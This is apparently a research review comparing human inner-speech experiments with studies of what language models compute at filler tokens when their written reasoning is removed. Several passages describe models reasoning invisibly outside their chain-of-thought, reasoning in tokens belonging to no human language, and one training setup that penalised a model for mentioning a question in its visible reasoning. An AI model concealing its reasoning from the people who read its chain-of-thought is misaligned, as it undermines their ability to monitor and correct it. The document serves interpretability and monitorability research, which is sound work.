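Articulatory suppression occupies the voice, but a person saying "a-b-c" still understands sentences and may be able to form them. Severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage such as a stroke, is a harder test. Geva and colleagues (2011) found in *Discrepancy between inner and overt speech* that people who have difficulty speaking may still have inner speech, so the most informative cases are people who have also lost much of their ability to understand language.

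Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three such people. They had great difficulty using grammar to tell who did what to whom, as in "the lion killed the man" and "the man killed the lion". But they could handle similar reversals in arithmetic, such as 5 − 12 and 12 − 5, without relying on English grammar. They could also solve problems with brackets this way, although the order of the steps depends on how the expression is built.

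Varley and Siegal (2000) had earlier found that a man with severe aphasia could judge the probable cause of an event and predict what a person with a mistaken belief would do. These cases are strong evidence that adults can reason in several ways with very little grammar, but weaker evidence that language is unnecessary for learning to reason, because all these people had used language for decades before their brain damage. Written problems also stay in view, so they place less demand on the verbal memory that people with aphasia often lack.

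Other people with aphasia do have trouble reasoning. Baldo and colleagues (2005), in *Is problem solving dependent on language?*, gave stroke patients a test in which they had to sort cards by colour, shape or number and notice when the rule changed. Patients with worse language tended to do worse. Perhaps they could no longer remind themselves of the rule in words, which would fit the task-switching results. But a large stroke that damages the brain's language areas often damages neighbouring areas too, so the correlation doesn't establish whether the loss of language caused the difficulty. A single case of someone reasoning well despite severe aphasia is more informative here, because it shows that the reasoning can survive.

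### A tool for talking or a medium of thought?

In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) draw heavily on aphasia to argue that every kind of thinking researchers have tested can occur without language. They also argue that people with intact language can still have serious difficulties with reasoning. Brain imaging supports their view, as the areas that respond strongly to sentences respond little when people do arithmetic or solve logical puzzles. They add that languages seem well suited to communication. For example, frequent words tend to be short, which saves speakers effort.

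The philosophers Peter Carruthers and Andy Clark both give language a part in thinking, but for different reasons. In *The cognitive functions of language* (2002), Carruthers proposes that the mind contains specialised systems that cannot directly combine their information. One might represent the shape of a room and another the colour of a wall, and a sentence would join the two. In *Magic words* (1998), Clark proposes that language is a tool that complements the brain's other ways of representing things. It lets people remind themselves of a plan, direct their attention, or hold an idea steady while they examine it. His proposal doesn't require people to think in sentences.

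The experiment in the room with the blue wall was among Carruthers's best evidence, but later experiments have greatly weakened it. A defender of Carruthers could reply that repeating speech occupies only the voice, and that the mind still forms sentences. That may be true, but then the original result no longer supports the theory either, because the same repetition was supposed to have stopped people from combining colour and shape.

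*Talking to Ourselves* presents a more recent argument, based on abstract concepts. Some things have no typical look or sound, so people may be unable to represent them without language, and brain-imaging studies find that abstract concepts tend to activate language areas more than concrete ones do. The argument uses a broad definition of inner speech that includes any silent use of the language faculty, with or without an inner voice, so experiments that only occupy the voice can't refute it. However, greater activity in language areas doesn't show that the concepts depend on those areas. People might think about justice in some other way while the word also comes to mind. A better test would be whether someone with severe aphasia can still reason about such concepts, though it is hard to set a problem about justice without using words.

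The simplest explanation of why people with severe aphasia can do arithmetic, and why talking so seldom disturbs visual puzzles, is Fedorenko and colleagues' claim that language is not necessary for these kinds of thought. That claim does not explain why people do worse on an uncued list when they can't talk to themselves, but Clark's view does. On his view, a silent "plus" works much as a printed plus sign does, so it helps less when the sign is already on the page. Clark can also accept that people with little inner speech switch tasks normally, since people who lack one tool may use another.

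These two positions conflict less than they appear to. People can use a tool for communication to leave themselves a message for a second later, and the word "minus" would help even if the subtraction itself didn't happen in words. The larger disagreement is with the stronger view that some thoughts consist of sentences. The clearest support for that view would be a kind of thinking that people reliably lose along with language and can't recover by using signs, pictures or their fingers. Researchers have not yet found a convincing example in studies of suppression or aphasia.

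## What models can still do when reasoning text is replaced by filler tokens

An experimenter can take words away from a model more completely than from a person. In a filler test, the experimenter adds the same sequence, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, after every question and makes the model answer immediately.

The experimenter then compares this score with the model's score when it answers immediately, to see whether the filler made any difference. Comparing it with the score after ordinary reasoning text shows how much of the usual benefit the filler recovers.

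Models tend to start reasoning even when the instructions forbid it. To prevent this, researchers usually show the model several solved examples in the format they want, then start its reply with "Answer:" so that it can add little except the answer.

### From no benefit to some

In early tests, models did no better with filler tokens than when they answered directly. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced a commercial model's reasoning text with dots. In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, Sachan had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 write something like "a b c d e" before solving a problem. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman pointed out in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that models of this kind might be unable to use filler at all, or larger ones might learn to.

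Some models can benefit from filler tokens after special training. Pfau and his co-authors got small models to use dots on simple mathematical tasks, but only after training them on reasoning whose steps could run in parallel. In *Think before you speak* (2023), Goyal and colleagues trained a model from the outset with up to 50 copies of a special pause token before its answers, and it improved on school mathematics and common-sense questions. The results were mixed when they introduced the token only late in training.

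Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, tested filler on open models that they had not trained to use it. They inserted between 16 and 8,192 spaces, dots, dashes or similar characters into multiple-choice exam questions. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained up to 12.4 percentage points, and larger models gained less. This is weak evidence of extra calculation, because many exam questions depend on knowing a fact, and the filler might only change which letter a weak model tends to pick. With more than 1,024 filler tokens, accuracy nearly always fell to between 20% and 30%, which is about chance for four options.

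In December 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported that several leading models did better on mathematics problems when given filler tokens, although nobody had trained them to use filler. *Reading Between the Dots* cites a later result of Greenblatt's, in which 300 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 34% on questions that require finding three facts in succession. By then the remaining questions were which models benefited from filler without being trained to use it, and why.

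### Counting to 100 before answering

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, published in July 2026, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda tested 13 models on 1,000 problems per task. The arithmetic problems had five to seven operations. A shorter example is ((1 + 3) − (15 mod 7)) × 2, where "mod" gives the remainder after division. The multiplication problems had two four-digit numbers. Each model saw ten solved examples and then answered either directly or after filler consisting of the numbers from 1 to 100. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models.

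| Model | Arithmetic, direct | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, direct | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
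| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

Outsiders could not write the start of a reply for three of the 13 models. Of the other ten, only the first three in the table clearly improved at arithmetic, and the remaining seven changed by less than three points. Six of the ten gained at least three points in multiplication.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gain in the study, from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic, but this result is also the least trustworthy. The researchers could not write the start of the reply for this model and two others, so they asked it to count instead. It wrote out real reasoning in about 90% of its replies, particularly on harder problems. The researchers discarded those replies, so the high score comes mainly from problems easy enough for the model to answer without reasoning.

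Some models may have been too strong or too weak to benefit from filler. GPT-5.5 answered 99.8% of the arithmetic problems correctly without it, so it had almost no room to improve. A model that can barely do a task may be unable to use the filler. But DeepSeek V3.2 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on arithmetic without filler and still gained nothing from it, so ability at the task can't be the whole explanation.

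The choice of filler also mattered. The researchers tried 17 sequences, including Fibonacci numbers, digits of pi, animal names and repetitions of the word "pause". Almost all of them helped Claude Opus 4.5. With Qwen3-235B, random numbers and digits of pi lowered multiplication scores when the model saw no solved examples, and raised them when it saw ten. With Qwen3.5-397B, animal names reduced the multiplication score from 90.6% to zero, but the model had stopped giving short answers and was producing very long outputs, so the drop is weak evidence about its ability to multiply.

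If filler helped only by making the input longer, all sequences of the same length should work about equally well. Alternatively, filler might act as a hint, perhaps by suggesting that the question deserves care. Two further tests with Claude Opus 4.5 count against this. Removing the sentence telling the model about the filler made no difference. Repeating the word "pause" after a multiplication problem raised accuracy from 71.8% to 80.7%, but repeating it before the problem raised accuracy only to 73.4%. A hint should have worked in either place, unless hints affect the model only when they come last. The model can't use filler before a problem to process that problem, because each layer can use only the current token and earlier ones.

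Rewarding Qwen3-235B for correct answers after filler did not reliably make the filler more useful. The model quickly began to strongly favour some kinds of filler, such as colours and fruits in the multiplication task, but filler gave it no lasting advantage over having none.

### What happens at the dots

A model could score better with filler without calculating anything at the filler tokens. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, also July 2026) examined the internals of two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. It used tasks whose intermediate results are known in advance. For example, to answer "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", the model has to find 74 and 6 before it can give 80.

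The largest improvement came on systems of equations. A simplified problem might state that ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and ask for 3da − 79. The solver has to compute 102, then 81, 243 and finally 164. DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of such problems directly and 61% with filler. Kimi K2 went from 18% to 36%. DeepSeek V3 improved much less at adding two atomic numbers or similar facts, from 21% to 24%. As filler, dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well on the task where the researchers compared them most fully, but scrambled versions of the sequences worked less well.

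The researchers used a technique called the logit lens to see what the model had calculated at each dot. It converts a token's list of numbers after a given layer into the word or number that the model would most likely produce if that layer were its last. When the model had two facts to add, the first number was easiest to read at the early dots and the second at later dots, while the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. In the systems of equations, the value of the middle variable (81 in the example) was among the two most prominent numbers in 82% of the problems that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly.

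When DeepSeek V3 gave a wrong sum, both facts were often readable at the filler dots, but their sum was not. In these cases the model seems to have retrieved both numbers, such as 74 and 6, but not added them.

Even if a number can be read at the dots, the model might not use it to answer. To test this, the researchers took two questions that differed in one fact, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93 (128) and the age at which Beethoven died plus 93 (149). They ran the model on the Mozart question but replaced the stored numbers at the dots with those from the Beethoven question. The visible text stayed the same.

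Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. With the systems of equations, the other question's answer rose from 236th to 15th place, and the model gave it 6% of the time. A transplant changed the model's answer in 35% of these cases, usually to a number that was wrong for both questions.

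Full swaps were therefore uncommon, but general damage can't explain the rise in rank, because it wouldn't favour one particular wrong number. The effect also depended on which positions were transplanted. For questions about two facts, the researchers transplanted only the 12 positions where they could most often read the first fact. This had 93% of the effect of transplanting all of them, while transplanting the other 41 had little effect.

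Filler also changed how information from the question reached the answer. At one middle layer of DeepSeek V3, the position that produces the answer normally drew about 16% of its information directly from the question. With filler, this fell to 3 or 4%, and up to 18% came from the filler dots, which drew on the question themselves. For these tasks and models, the filler therefore works as a place to hold and combine results.

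### A gain that did not need the question

The same explanation does not fit every gain. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* changed what the filler tokens in Qwen3-235B could draw on. A model's layers get information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, which a mask can block between chosen positions. The paper gave the model multiplication problems with no solved examples and blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, including the problem. The position that produced the answer could still attend to both the problem and the filler.

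Direct answers were right 57.3% of the time. Counting raised this to 60.9%, and accuracy was still 60.7% when the mask blocked the filler tokens' access to the two numbers. Those tokens couldn't have helped to multiply the numbers, so the benefit must have come from something else, such as the answer's later position in the text or a change in how the model spread its attention over the prompt.

This was a gain of less than four points in one model with one type of filler. When the model saw ten solved examples, counting did not improve multiplication in the main version of this test, so there was no gain for the mask to remove. In another test, the same model had to count the variables in a piece of code. The researchers could predict the right answer more accurately from the model's internal states at animal-name filler than from its states at Fibonacci filler or without filler. Animal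 names also improved the model's answers more than Fibonacci filler did. But the model may not use the information that researchers can extract from it, so the transplants in DeepSeek V3 are stronger evidence.

A higher score with filler could have at least two causes. The model may work on the question at the filler positions, or the filler may only change how the model processes the prompt. Researchers need to examine the filler positions or block them to find out which.

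### More columns, the same number of rows

Filler tokens, such as dots, give a model more room for parallel calculation without lengthening the chain of dependent steps. DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers, and each layer processes every token, so 100 dots add about 6,000 layer computations. But a calculation that depends on another has to happen in a later layer, so the longest possible chain still passes through only about 60 layers.

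A generated token takes a result from the top row to the bottom of the next column, so the chain can climb through all 60 layers again. For a model with $L$ layers and $n$ extra tokens before the answer, the longest chain is

$$d_{\text{filler}} \leq L, \qquad d_{\text{generated}} \leq (n+1)L \approx nL.$$

With 100 generated tokens, DeepSeek V3 could have a chain of about 6,000 layers. Real reasoning texts will use less than this, because each token passes on only the choice of one word or symbol, and many words, such as "so" and "the", have little to do with the calculation.

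The second limit does not apply when the model generates the filler itself. A dot that could only have been a dot carries no information about what the previous pass computed. The results are consistent with this. Given suitable examples, Kimi K2.5 produced its own filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 29% to 39% with 25 dots and to 46% with 25 counting tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.0% in multiplication when it wrote "pause" repeatedly itself and 80.7% when the researchers typed the words, a difference that could be due to chance.

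Counting layers gives only a rough measure of how many steps a model can take in sequence, because each layer involves more than one calculation. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead counts elementary steps, each of which combines at most two numbers. Adding four numbers takes two steps, since two pairs can be added at once and then their totals. Adding 1,000 numbers this way takes only ten. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, the paper calculates that one pass over $T$ tokens takes at most $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ steps in sequence. The limit is about 11,475 steps for a prompt of 200 tokens. Adding 200 filler dots doubles the length but raises the limit to only about 11,495, an increase of less than 0.2%.

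The extra columns are useful when a task contains many calculations that don't depend on one another. *Think before you speak* gives a theoretical argument that pause tokens help when a task has more of these calculations than the input has tokens and the layers have enough parameters to carry them out. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by the usual written method takes 16 separate single-digit products, and a short question may have fewer tokens than that. More columns could help if models multiply this way, but nobody has shown that they do.

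London and Kanade (2025) prove in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that filler tokens can, in principle, expand what a model can compute. They consider circuits of simple logical gates, with a fixed number of layers however long the input is. In their construction, each filler token stands for one gate or one wire between gates, and two layers of the model compute one layer of the circuit. With enough filler, a model whose internal numbers have fixed precision can compute every function that such circuits can, including some that it cannot compute without filler.

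They also trained small two-layer models to decide whether a row of 0s and 1s contained an odd number of 1s. The models learned to do this with filler tokens but apparently could not learn it without them.

In the same paper, London and Kanade prove that for any fixed number of layers, some deeper model can solve problems that the shallower one can't, even if the filler grows as any fixed power of the input's length. Models that generate their own intermediate tokens don't have this limit. Given enough tokens, they can in principle solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of the input's length. These results are about what a model could do with some setting of its parameters, and don't establish that training would find that setting.

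### One pass, spread out

Filler roughly doubled the models' scores on the systems of equations, even though the steps from 51 to 164 have to happen in order. This only seems to contradict the argument, because the chain has four steps and DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers. The model already had enough depth, as the 31% of problems it solved directly suggested. It probably lacked room to carry out each step reliably before it had to answer.

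*Reading Between the Dots* supports this explanation by comparing where intermediate values appeared in DeepSeek V3, using 500 problems in each condition. When the model answered directly, the values appeared at the answer position, with early steps of the problem in lower layers and later steps in higher ones. With 25 dots, the values followed the same order across layers but were spread out across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the point where the model wrote it.

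Filler processing therefore looks like a single pass with more space, as the grid predicts. To silently write a derivation at the dots, a model would have to return each result to the first layer, and typed dots give it no way to do that. The comparison covers one task and relies on averages that the researchers inspected by eye, so it can't show that the model follows exactly the same procedure in both cases.

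### What writing the steps adds

Filler tokens recover part of the benefit of reasoning text. In the study of 13 models, the gains from filler were small compared with those from real reasoning on the same problems, and several models gained nothing. Writing out the steps can also help with problems that have no independent parts to compute in parallel across the extra tokens.

The failed additions suggest one reason. Suppose a model identifies tungsten's atomic number only at layer 50 of 60, but the part of the network that adds numbers well is at layer 30. The number then comes too late for that part to add 6 to it. If the model had written "74", the number would have entered the next pass at the first layer, and every layer could have used it. Filler dots can't return the number to the earlier layers, however many there are.

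A filler test removes the stated plan, the written results and the longer chain of steps all at once, so it is hard to tell which loss caused the gap between filler and reasoning text. A poor result with filler doesn't refute the computation account or show that the meaning of the words matters, because much of the computation that reasoning text makes possible is sequential, and filler doesn't supply it.

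Models can also return results to the first layer without using words. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, discuss models that feed their internal lists of numbers directly back into the first layer. The chain grows with every round, as it does with generated words, but there is no text to read. In *Thinking Without Words* (2026), Ramji and colleagues train a model to reason in abstract tokens that belong to no human language. Unlike filler, these tokens can differ from one question to the next, so they can pass on a result. If methods like these came to match written reasoning, the advantage of reasoning text over filler would have little to do with its being in English.

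Other designs increase the number of rows. Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs its 22 layers twice, so one pass goes through 44. Such a model can complete longer chains of steps before it writes anything. Depth has grown slowly among ordinary models. No open model that reasons in ordinary text exceeds 17,000 steps per pass by the measure Sheffield and colleagues use, which resembles Brown-Cohen's. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that its current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth.

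Models have nevertheless become better at answering without reasoning text. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers (2026) found that this ability improves as models get better at predicting ordinary text, and with some design changes. If one model can solve a problem only by writing out steps, its successor may solve it in a single pass. Which problems a model can solve with filler and which require written steps therefore has to be determined separately for each model, even though the formula that limits filler to $L$ layers stays the same.

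## Whether blocked inner speech and filler tokens are comparable tests

In articulatory suppression, a person says "a, b, c" while doing a sum. In a filler-token test, a model gets "a b c" before it answers. Both replace words that might have helped with nonsense, which makes them forms of ablation, or removing or replacing one part of a system to find out what depended on it. However, suppression often lowers people's scores, while filler sometimes raises a model's.

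Part of the reason is that the two tests use different baselines. Psychologists compare suppression with a condition in which people can talk to themselves. Filler tests compare filler tokens with a direct answer, where the model has already lost its reasoning text. A drop in performance under suppression is therefore a loss from normal thinking, while a gain from filler only partly restores what the model lost without its reasoning text.

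The nonsense also affects people and models differently. Saying "a, b, c" occupies a person's mouth, speech planning and some attention, all of which they may need to do the sum. A model doesn't have to generate filler that is typed into its prompt, and this filler takes no computation away from the question's tokens.

### Four conditions

The table also includes the simplest condition on each side. In silent waiting, a person has as much time as under suppression but doesn't have to say anything.

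| Condition | Words about the task | Processing before the answer | Memory | Competing load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression (person) | Mostly blocked | Continues for as long as the person has | No silent repetition, but pictures, fingers and the page remain | Speaking and keeping the rhythm |
| Silent waiting (person) | Available as inner speech | Continues for as long as the person has | All the usual means | None |
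| Filler tokens (model) | None written | More in parallel, but no longer chain of steps | The question stays in the input, and filler positions can hold results | No second task, though some sequences disrupt the model |
| Direct answer (model) | None written | One pass with no added positions | The question stays in the input, with fewer positions to hold results | None |

A person who waits in silence can still say "carry the 1" to themselves, so silent waiting is more like letting a model reason in private than like giving it filler tokens. It resembles filler only in giving people extra time without adding a task. Suppressing inner speech removes the words, as filler does, but it adds a mental load that filler doesn't.

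Because of that load, silence is a poor control for suppression, though some experiments use it. In one experiment in *Language and Short-Term Memory*, people either stayed silent or counted "one, two, three" under their breath in time with a cross that flashed twice a second. *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* reports that suppression lowered recall even in a visuo-spatial task with a grid. Suppression may have stopped people from describing the grid to themselves, or speaking may have been a burden in itself. *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* (De Livio, Gervasi and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeats Emerson and Miyake's advice to compare suppression with another secondary task about equally demanding.

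### A filler test for people

A filler-token test gives a model extra processing without any reasoning text. To run an equivalent test on people, an experimenter would have to block their inner speech throughout and vary only how long they have to think.

Suppose people see a sum such as 58 + 67, which stays on the screen because a model's question stays in its input. A tone makes them answer after either one second or six. Until then they either repeat "the" or tap a foot. If $P$ is the percentage of correct answers, the gain from extra time is

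$$G_{\text{the}} = P_{\text{the, 6 s}} - P_{\text{the, 1 s}}, \qquad G_{\text{tap}} = P_{\text{tap, 6 s}} - P_{\text{tap, 1 s}}.$$

$G_{\text{the}}$ corresponds to the gain from filler. $G_{\text{tap}}$ is closer to the gain from reasoning text, since people who tap can still talk to themselves. If extra time raised accuracy from 40% to 60% with "the" and from 45% to 85% with tapping, the gain would be 20 points without inner speech and 40 with it.

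Humming would be a useful third task because it occupies the voice without forming words. *Induction of nitric oxide via humming does not improve short-term cognitive performance* describes an experiment in which people tried to remember seven letters while they kept quiet, repeated "1 2 3 4" or hummed. If the phonological loop holds speech sounds, humming should not interfere with remembering the letters. If people then gained more from extra time while humming than while repeating "the", that would suggest that saying words, rather than using the voice, reduces the gain.

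Even this experiment would only partly match filler. In six seconds, a person can use the result of one step in the next, whereas filler dots only let a model do more computation in parallel. Extra time for a person is therefore more like running a model's layers twice. No instruction can briefly give people more parallel capacity, so filler has no exact human equivalent.

### A suppression test for models

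Suppression stops people from using inner speech they would otherwise have used, and gives them a second task. A comparable test would take a model that normally writes out its reasoning and make it write something irrelevant instead. Some models have already generated their own filler, but writing dots demands little of them. Counting down from 1,000 in sevens would be better, because each forward pass that produces part of "993" or "986" has to compute the countdown as well as anything it calculates about the question.

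The model test also needs an equivalent of foot tapping, a control that adds a second task but leaves the words available. In this control, the model could write its usual reasoning and add the next number of the countdown after each sentence. In the suppression condition, it would write the same numbers without the reasoning, and typed dots could make up the difference in length. A lower score without the reasoning would be hard to attribute to the countdown, since both conditions include it. The experimenter should also check the countdown for mistakes, because a model that neglected it would not have been under the extra load.

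One experiment in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* gave models a second task, though the filler was meant to help with it. Claude Opus 4.5 had to multiply two four-digit numbers, but reply "N/A" if the answer was odd. It did this for 33.5% of the odd answers when it replied directly and for 44.5% after filler that counted to 100. The products it gave were no less accurate than without the extra rule. Following this rule is only a modest achievement, because a product is odd only when both numbers are odd, so the model could just check their last digits. Filler made no significant difference to how well the model followed two harder rules about remainders.

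With filler, Qwen3-235B followed the odd-number rule in 98.8% of the relevant cases, up from none without it, but became much worse at multiplying. In Claude Opus 4.5, at least, filler allowed the model to do a second task without harming its performance on the main one. Suppression, by contrast, gives a person a second task without any extra capacity to do it.

### Which nonsense to use

Both procedures assume that the particular words or tokens used don't affect the result. De Livio and colleagues reviewed 147 experimental studies of suppression from the past decade, in which people repeated items such as "la", "December" or "753". Most of the studies did not justify their choice of item by predicting its effect. De Livio and colleagues found none that tested whether repeating long words interferes more than repeating short ones.

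The effect of blocking inner speech may depend on what people repeat. "Monday" may bring other ideas to mind, while "ta" probably won't. Repeating "753" requires remembering three digits, and more demanding material could disrupt even a task that doesn't involve words. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* (Logie, 2023) describes early experiments by Baddeley and Hitch in which people held letters or digits in memory while they reasoned. Holding three items did no harm, but holding six impaired both memory and reasoning.

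Piccardi, Bocchi and colleagues (2020), in *Chatting While Walking Does Not Interfere with Topographical Working Memory*, varied the meaning of the repeated words. An examiner walked a path across nine squares on the floor, some of which had pictures of landmarks such as a fountain, and students then walked the same path. In three experiments with 40 students each, the students repeated "cola", "right, left, back and forth", or the four compass directions while watching and walking. The researchers expected "right, left" to interfere most with memory for the path, since people might use those words to remember the turns.

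None of the words reliably shortened the paths students could remember. Students remembered paths of 6.25 squares on average with no second task and 5.88 while saying "cola". The corresponding averages were 5.86 and 6.53 in the "right, left" experiment, and 6.38 and 6.63 in the compass experiment. The test could detect interference, because pointing at sounds from different parts of the room cut the averages to between 3.74 and 4.91.

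This is good evidence that people can remember a short path without talking to themselves, but weak evidence that the meaning of the repeated words never matters. Saying "cola" did no measurable harm, so there was no effect for a more relevant word to increase. A better test would use a task that suppression does disrupt, such as alternating between adding and subtracting without cues. People could repeat either "plus, minus" out of step with the sums or two unrelated words of the same length.

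Researchers have compared different kinds of filler more thoroughly in models, where the choice affects performance, as it did for Qwen3-235B's multiplication. Jang and colleagues found that adding more than 64 padding tokens, which developers normally use to fill unused space, greatly lowered the scores of all but one of the models they tested.

The order of filler tokens also matters. In *Reading Between the Dots*, DeepSeek V3 scored about 10 points lower with scrambled numbers or letters than with ordered ones when it had to add a number to a fact. A person would find a scrambled sequence harder to recite, but the model didn't have to recite anything, so that difficulty can't explain its lower score. When Qwen3-235B counted variables in code, animal names followed by Fibonacci numbers gave most of the benefit of animal names alone. The reverse order was worse than Fibonacci numbers alone.

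The researchers then ran Qwen3-235B with Fibonacci filler but replaced some of its internal states with those from a run with animal-name filler. Replacing states in roughly the first third of the layers recovered over 90% of the performance difference between the two fillers, while replacing them in the last layers made performance worse. It was not enough to replace the states at a single position. One kind of filler is therefore a poor basis for a conclusion about filler in general, just as the single word "cola" is a poor basis for one about suppression in general.

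### When the score holds up under suppression

Researchers sometimes suppress inner speech to rule out a verbal strategy. In *Preparatory attention to visual features primarily relies on non-sensory representation*, people prepared to attend to a particular direction, which they might have done by silently repeating "leftward" or "rightward". Twelve people did the task with and without reading digits aloud to suppress inner speech, and were about equally accurate. The result was 3.45 times as likely if reading aloud had no effect as if it had one, and the study concluded that people had not been relying on words.

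But people may have switched strategy and pictured an arrow instead of repeating "leftward", as some of Wynn's students did. This objection applies to any ablation of a system that has more than one way to do a task. An unchanged score shows that the system can do the task without the removed part, but the system may still have used that part before the ablation.

Norris and colleagues suggest that suppression often works by making people change strategy. In earlier experiments, people who only had to judge whether written words rhymed made less than 10% more errors under suppression. Norris and colleagues asked people to both spot rhymes in short lists and remember the lists. For neighbouring rhymes with different spellings, such as "yacht" and "clot", detection fell from 92% in silence to 55% when people repeated "racket" aloud. On this account, people can still turn print into sound while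 speaking, but it is so hard that they stop when the task allows.

Averages can hide such changes. Logie argues that people do the same laboratory task in different ways, and that even one person may vary in how they do it. If ten out of 40 people relied on words and each lost eight points under suppression, while the rest lost none, the average would fall by only two points, which a small study could easily miss. It would help to ask people how they did each version of the task and to look at each person's results separately.

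People can also slip in some inner speech, perhaps without noticing. Someone who repeats "la" at their own pace can pause for half a second and think "carry the 1". An experimenter can make this harder by setting a fast beat and listening for gaps, but De Livio and colleagues found that researchers seldom used a metronome. A metronome also adds a sound to the task. In some studies people only mouthed the syllables or repeated them silently, so nobody could check whether they had stopped.

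Sense, Morey and colleagues (2016) draw a more careful conclusion from this kind of comparison in *Opportunity for verbalization does not improve visual change detection performance*. They found that people were no better at noticing visual changes when they were free to use words than when they were under suppression. In their title, they claim only that the opportunity to use words did not help, which remains true even if some people were silently naming what they saw.

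### When filler helps

A similar mistake is possible with models. If a model scores ten points higher with filler dots, it can evidently do something useful with them when it can't write out its reasoning. It may do something quite different when it can write, as DeepSeek V3's internal states suggested. Likewise, a person whose inner speech is suppressed may get a sum right by counting on their fingers instead, but this doesn't show that inner speech works by moving fingers.

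A drop in accuracy after reasoning text is removed can also wrongly suggest that the text's content was helping. In another experiment in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, researchers trained Qwen3-235B to write reasoning for two school mathematics questions in one reply, with a penalty for mentioning the second question while reasoning about the first. The model then answered 96.5% of the second questions correctly. When the researchers deleted the first passage of reasoning, accuracy fell to 94.4%, but replacing the passage with a single random token restored the original accuracy. The model had come to depend on having some text in that position, regardless of what it said.

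## Scratch paper and reasoning tokens as external memory

Most people who have to multiply 47 by 36 reach for a pencil or a phone. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define cognitive offloading as physical action that changes a task so that it demands less of the mind. Their examples include setting a reminder for an appointment, which stores information, and tilting the head to look at a rotated picture, which makes the picture easier to recognise without storing anything.

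Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, found epistemic actions in Tetris, a video game in which players turn and slide falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Some turns and slides did not bring the shape closer to its final place but let the player see how it would look, which was quicker and more reliable than imagining it. Later studies conflict on whether players do this more or less as they improve.

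### 47 × 36 in the head, on paper and in tokens

A person multiplying 47 by 36 in their head might split 36 into 30 and 6. They find 47 × 30 by adding 1200 and 210, which gives 1410. They have to remember that number while they find 47 × 6 by adding 240 and 42, which gives 282. Adding 282 to 1410 gives 1692. The hardest moment comes when they have 1410 and 240 in mind and still have to multiply 7 by 6, because they have to keep track of nine digits and remember what each number is for.

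On paper, the person writes 282 under 1410. While working out 282, they have to remember only the 4 carried from 7 × 6 = 42, and many people write that down too. The layout also simplifies the addition. With units under units and tens under tens, the person adds 0 and 2, 1 and 8, and 4 and 2, then copies the 1, without having to think of 1410 as a whole. Lining up the columns therefore stores the numbers and also makes the remaining problem easier, as turning a Tetris piece does.

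A model multiplying 47 by 36 might write "47 × 30 = 1410. 47 × 6 = 282. 1410 + 282 = 1692." It has not written 240 (40 × 6) or 42 (7 × 6), so if it uses those numbers at all, it computes them inside its layers. The table shows where each number has to be.

| Step | In the head | On paper | As reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding 1410 | Memory: 47, 36, and 1200 while finding 210 | Page: 47, 36. Memory: the carried 2 | Sequence: 47, 36. Layers: any unwritten parts, such as 1200 and 210 |
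| Finding 282 | Memory: 47, 6, 1410, and 240 while finding 42 | Page: 47, 36, 1410. Memory: the carried 4 | Sequence: 47, 36, 1410. Layers: any unwritten parts, such as 240 and 42 |
| Finding 1692 | Memory: 1410, 282, and a running total such as 1610 | Page: 1410, 282. Memory: only the current column | Sequence: 1410, 282. Layers: the sums of the digits |

The model writes its numbers in a line rather than in columns, so its layers still have to work out that the 4 in 1410 has the same place value as the first 2 in 282. Reasoning tokens therefore provide the same storage as paper, but less help from the layout.

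### When people write things down, and what they forget afterwards

In some experiments, reminders cut memory errors by a factor of ten or more, according to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*. But external aids take time and effort to set up, so people have to decide when they are worth using. *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments* describes this decision as strategic, since people offload more as a task gets harder and less when offloading takes more time or effort. It also reports that saving one list of words on a computer made it easier to learn the next.

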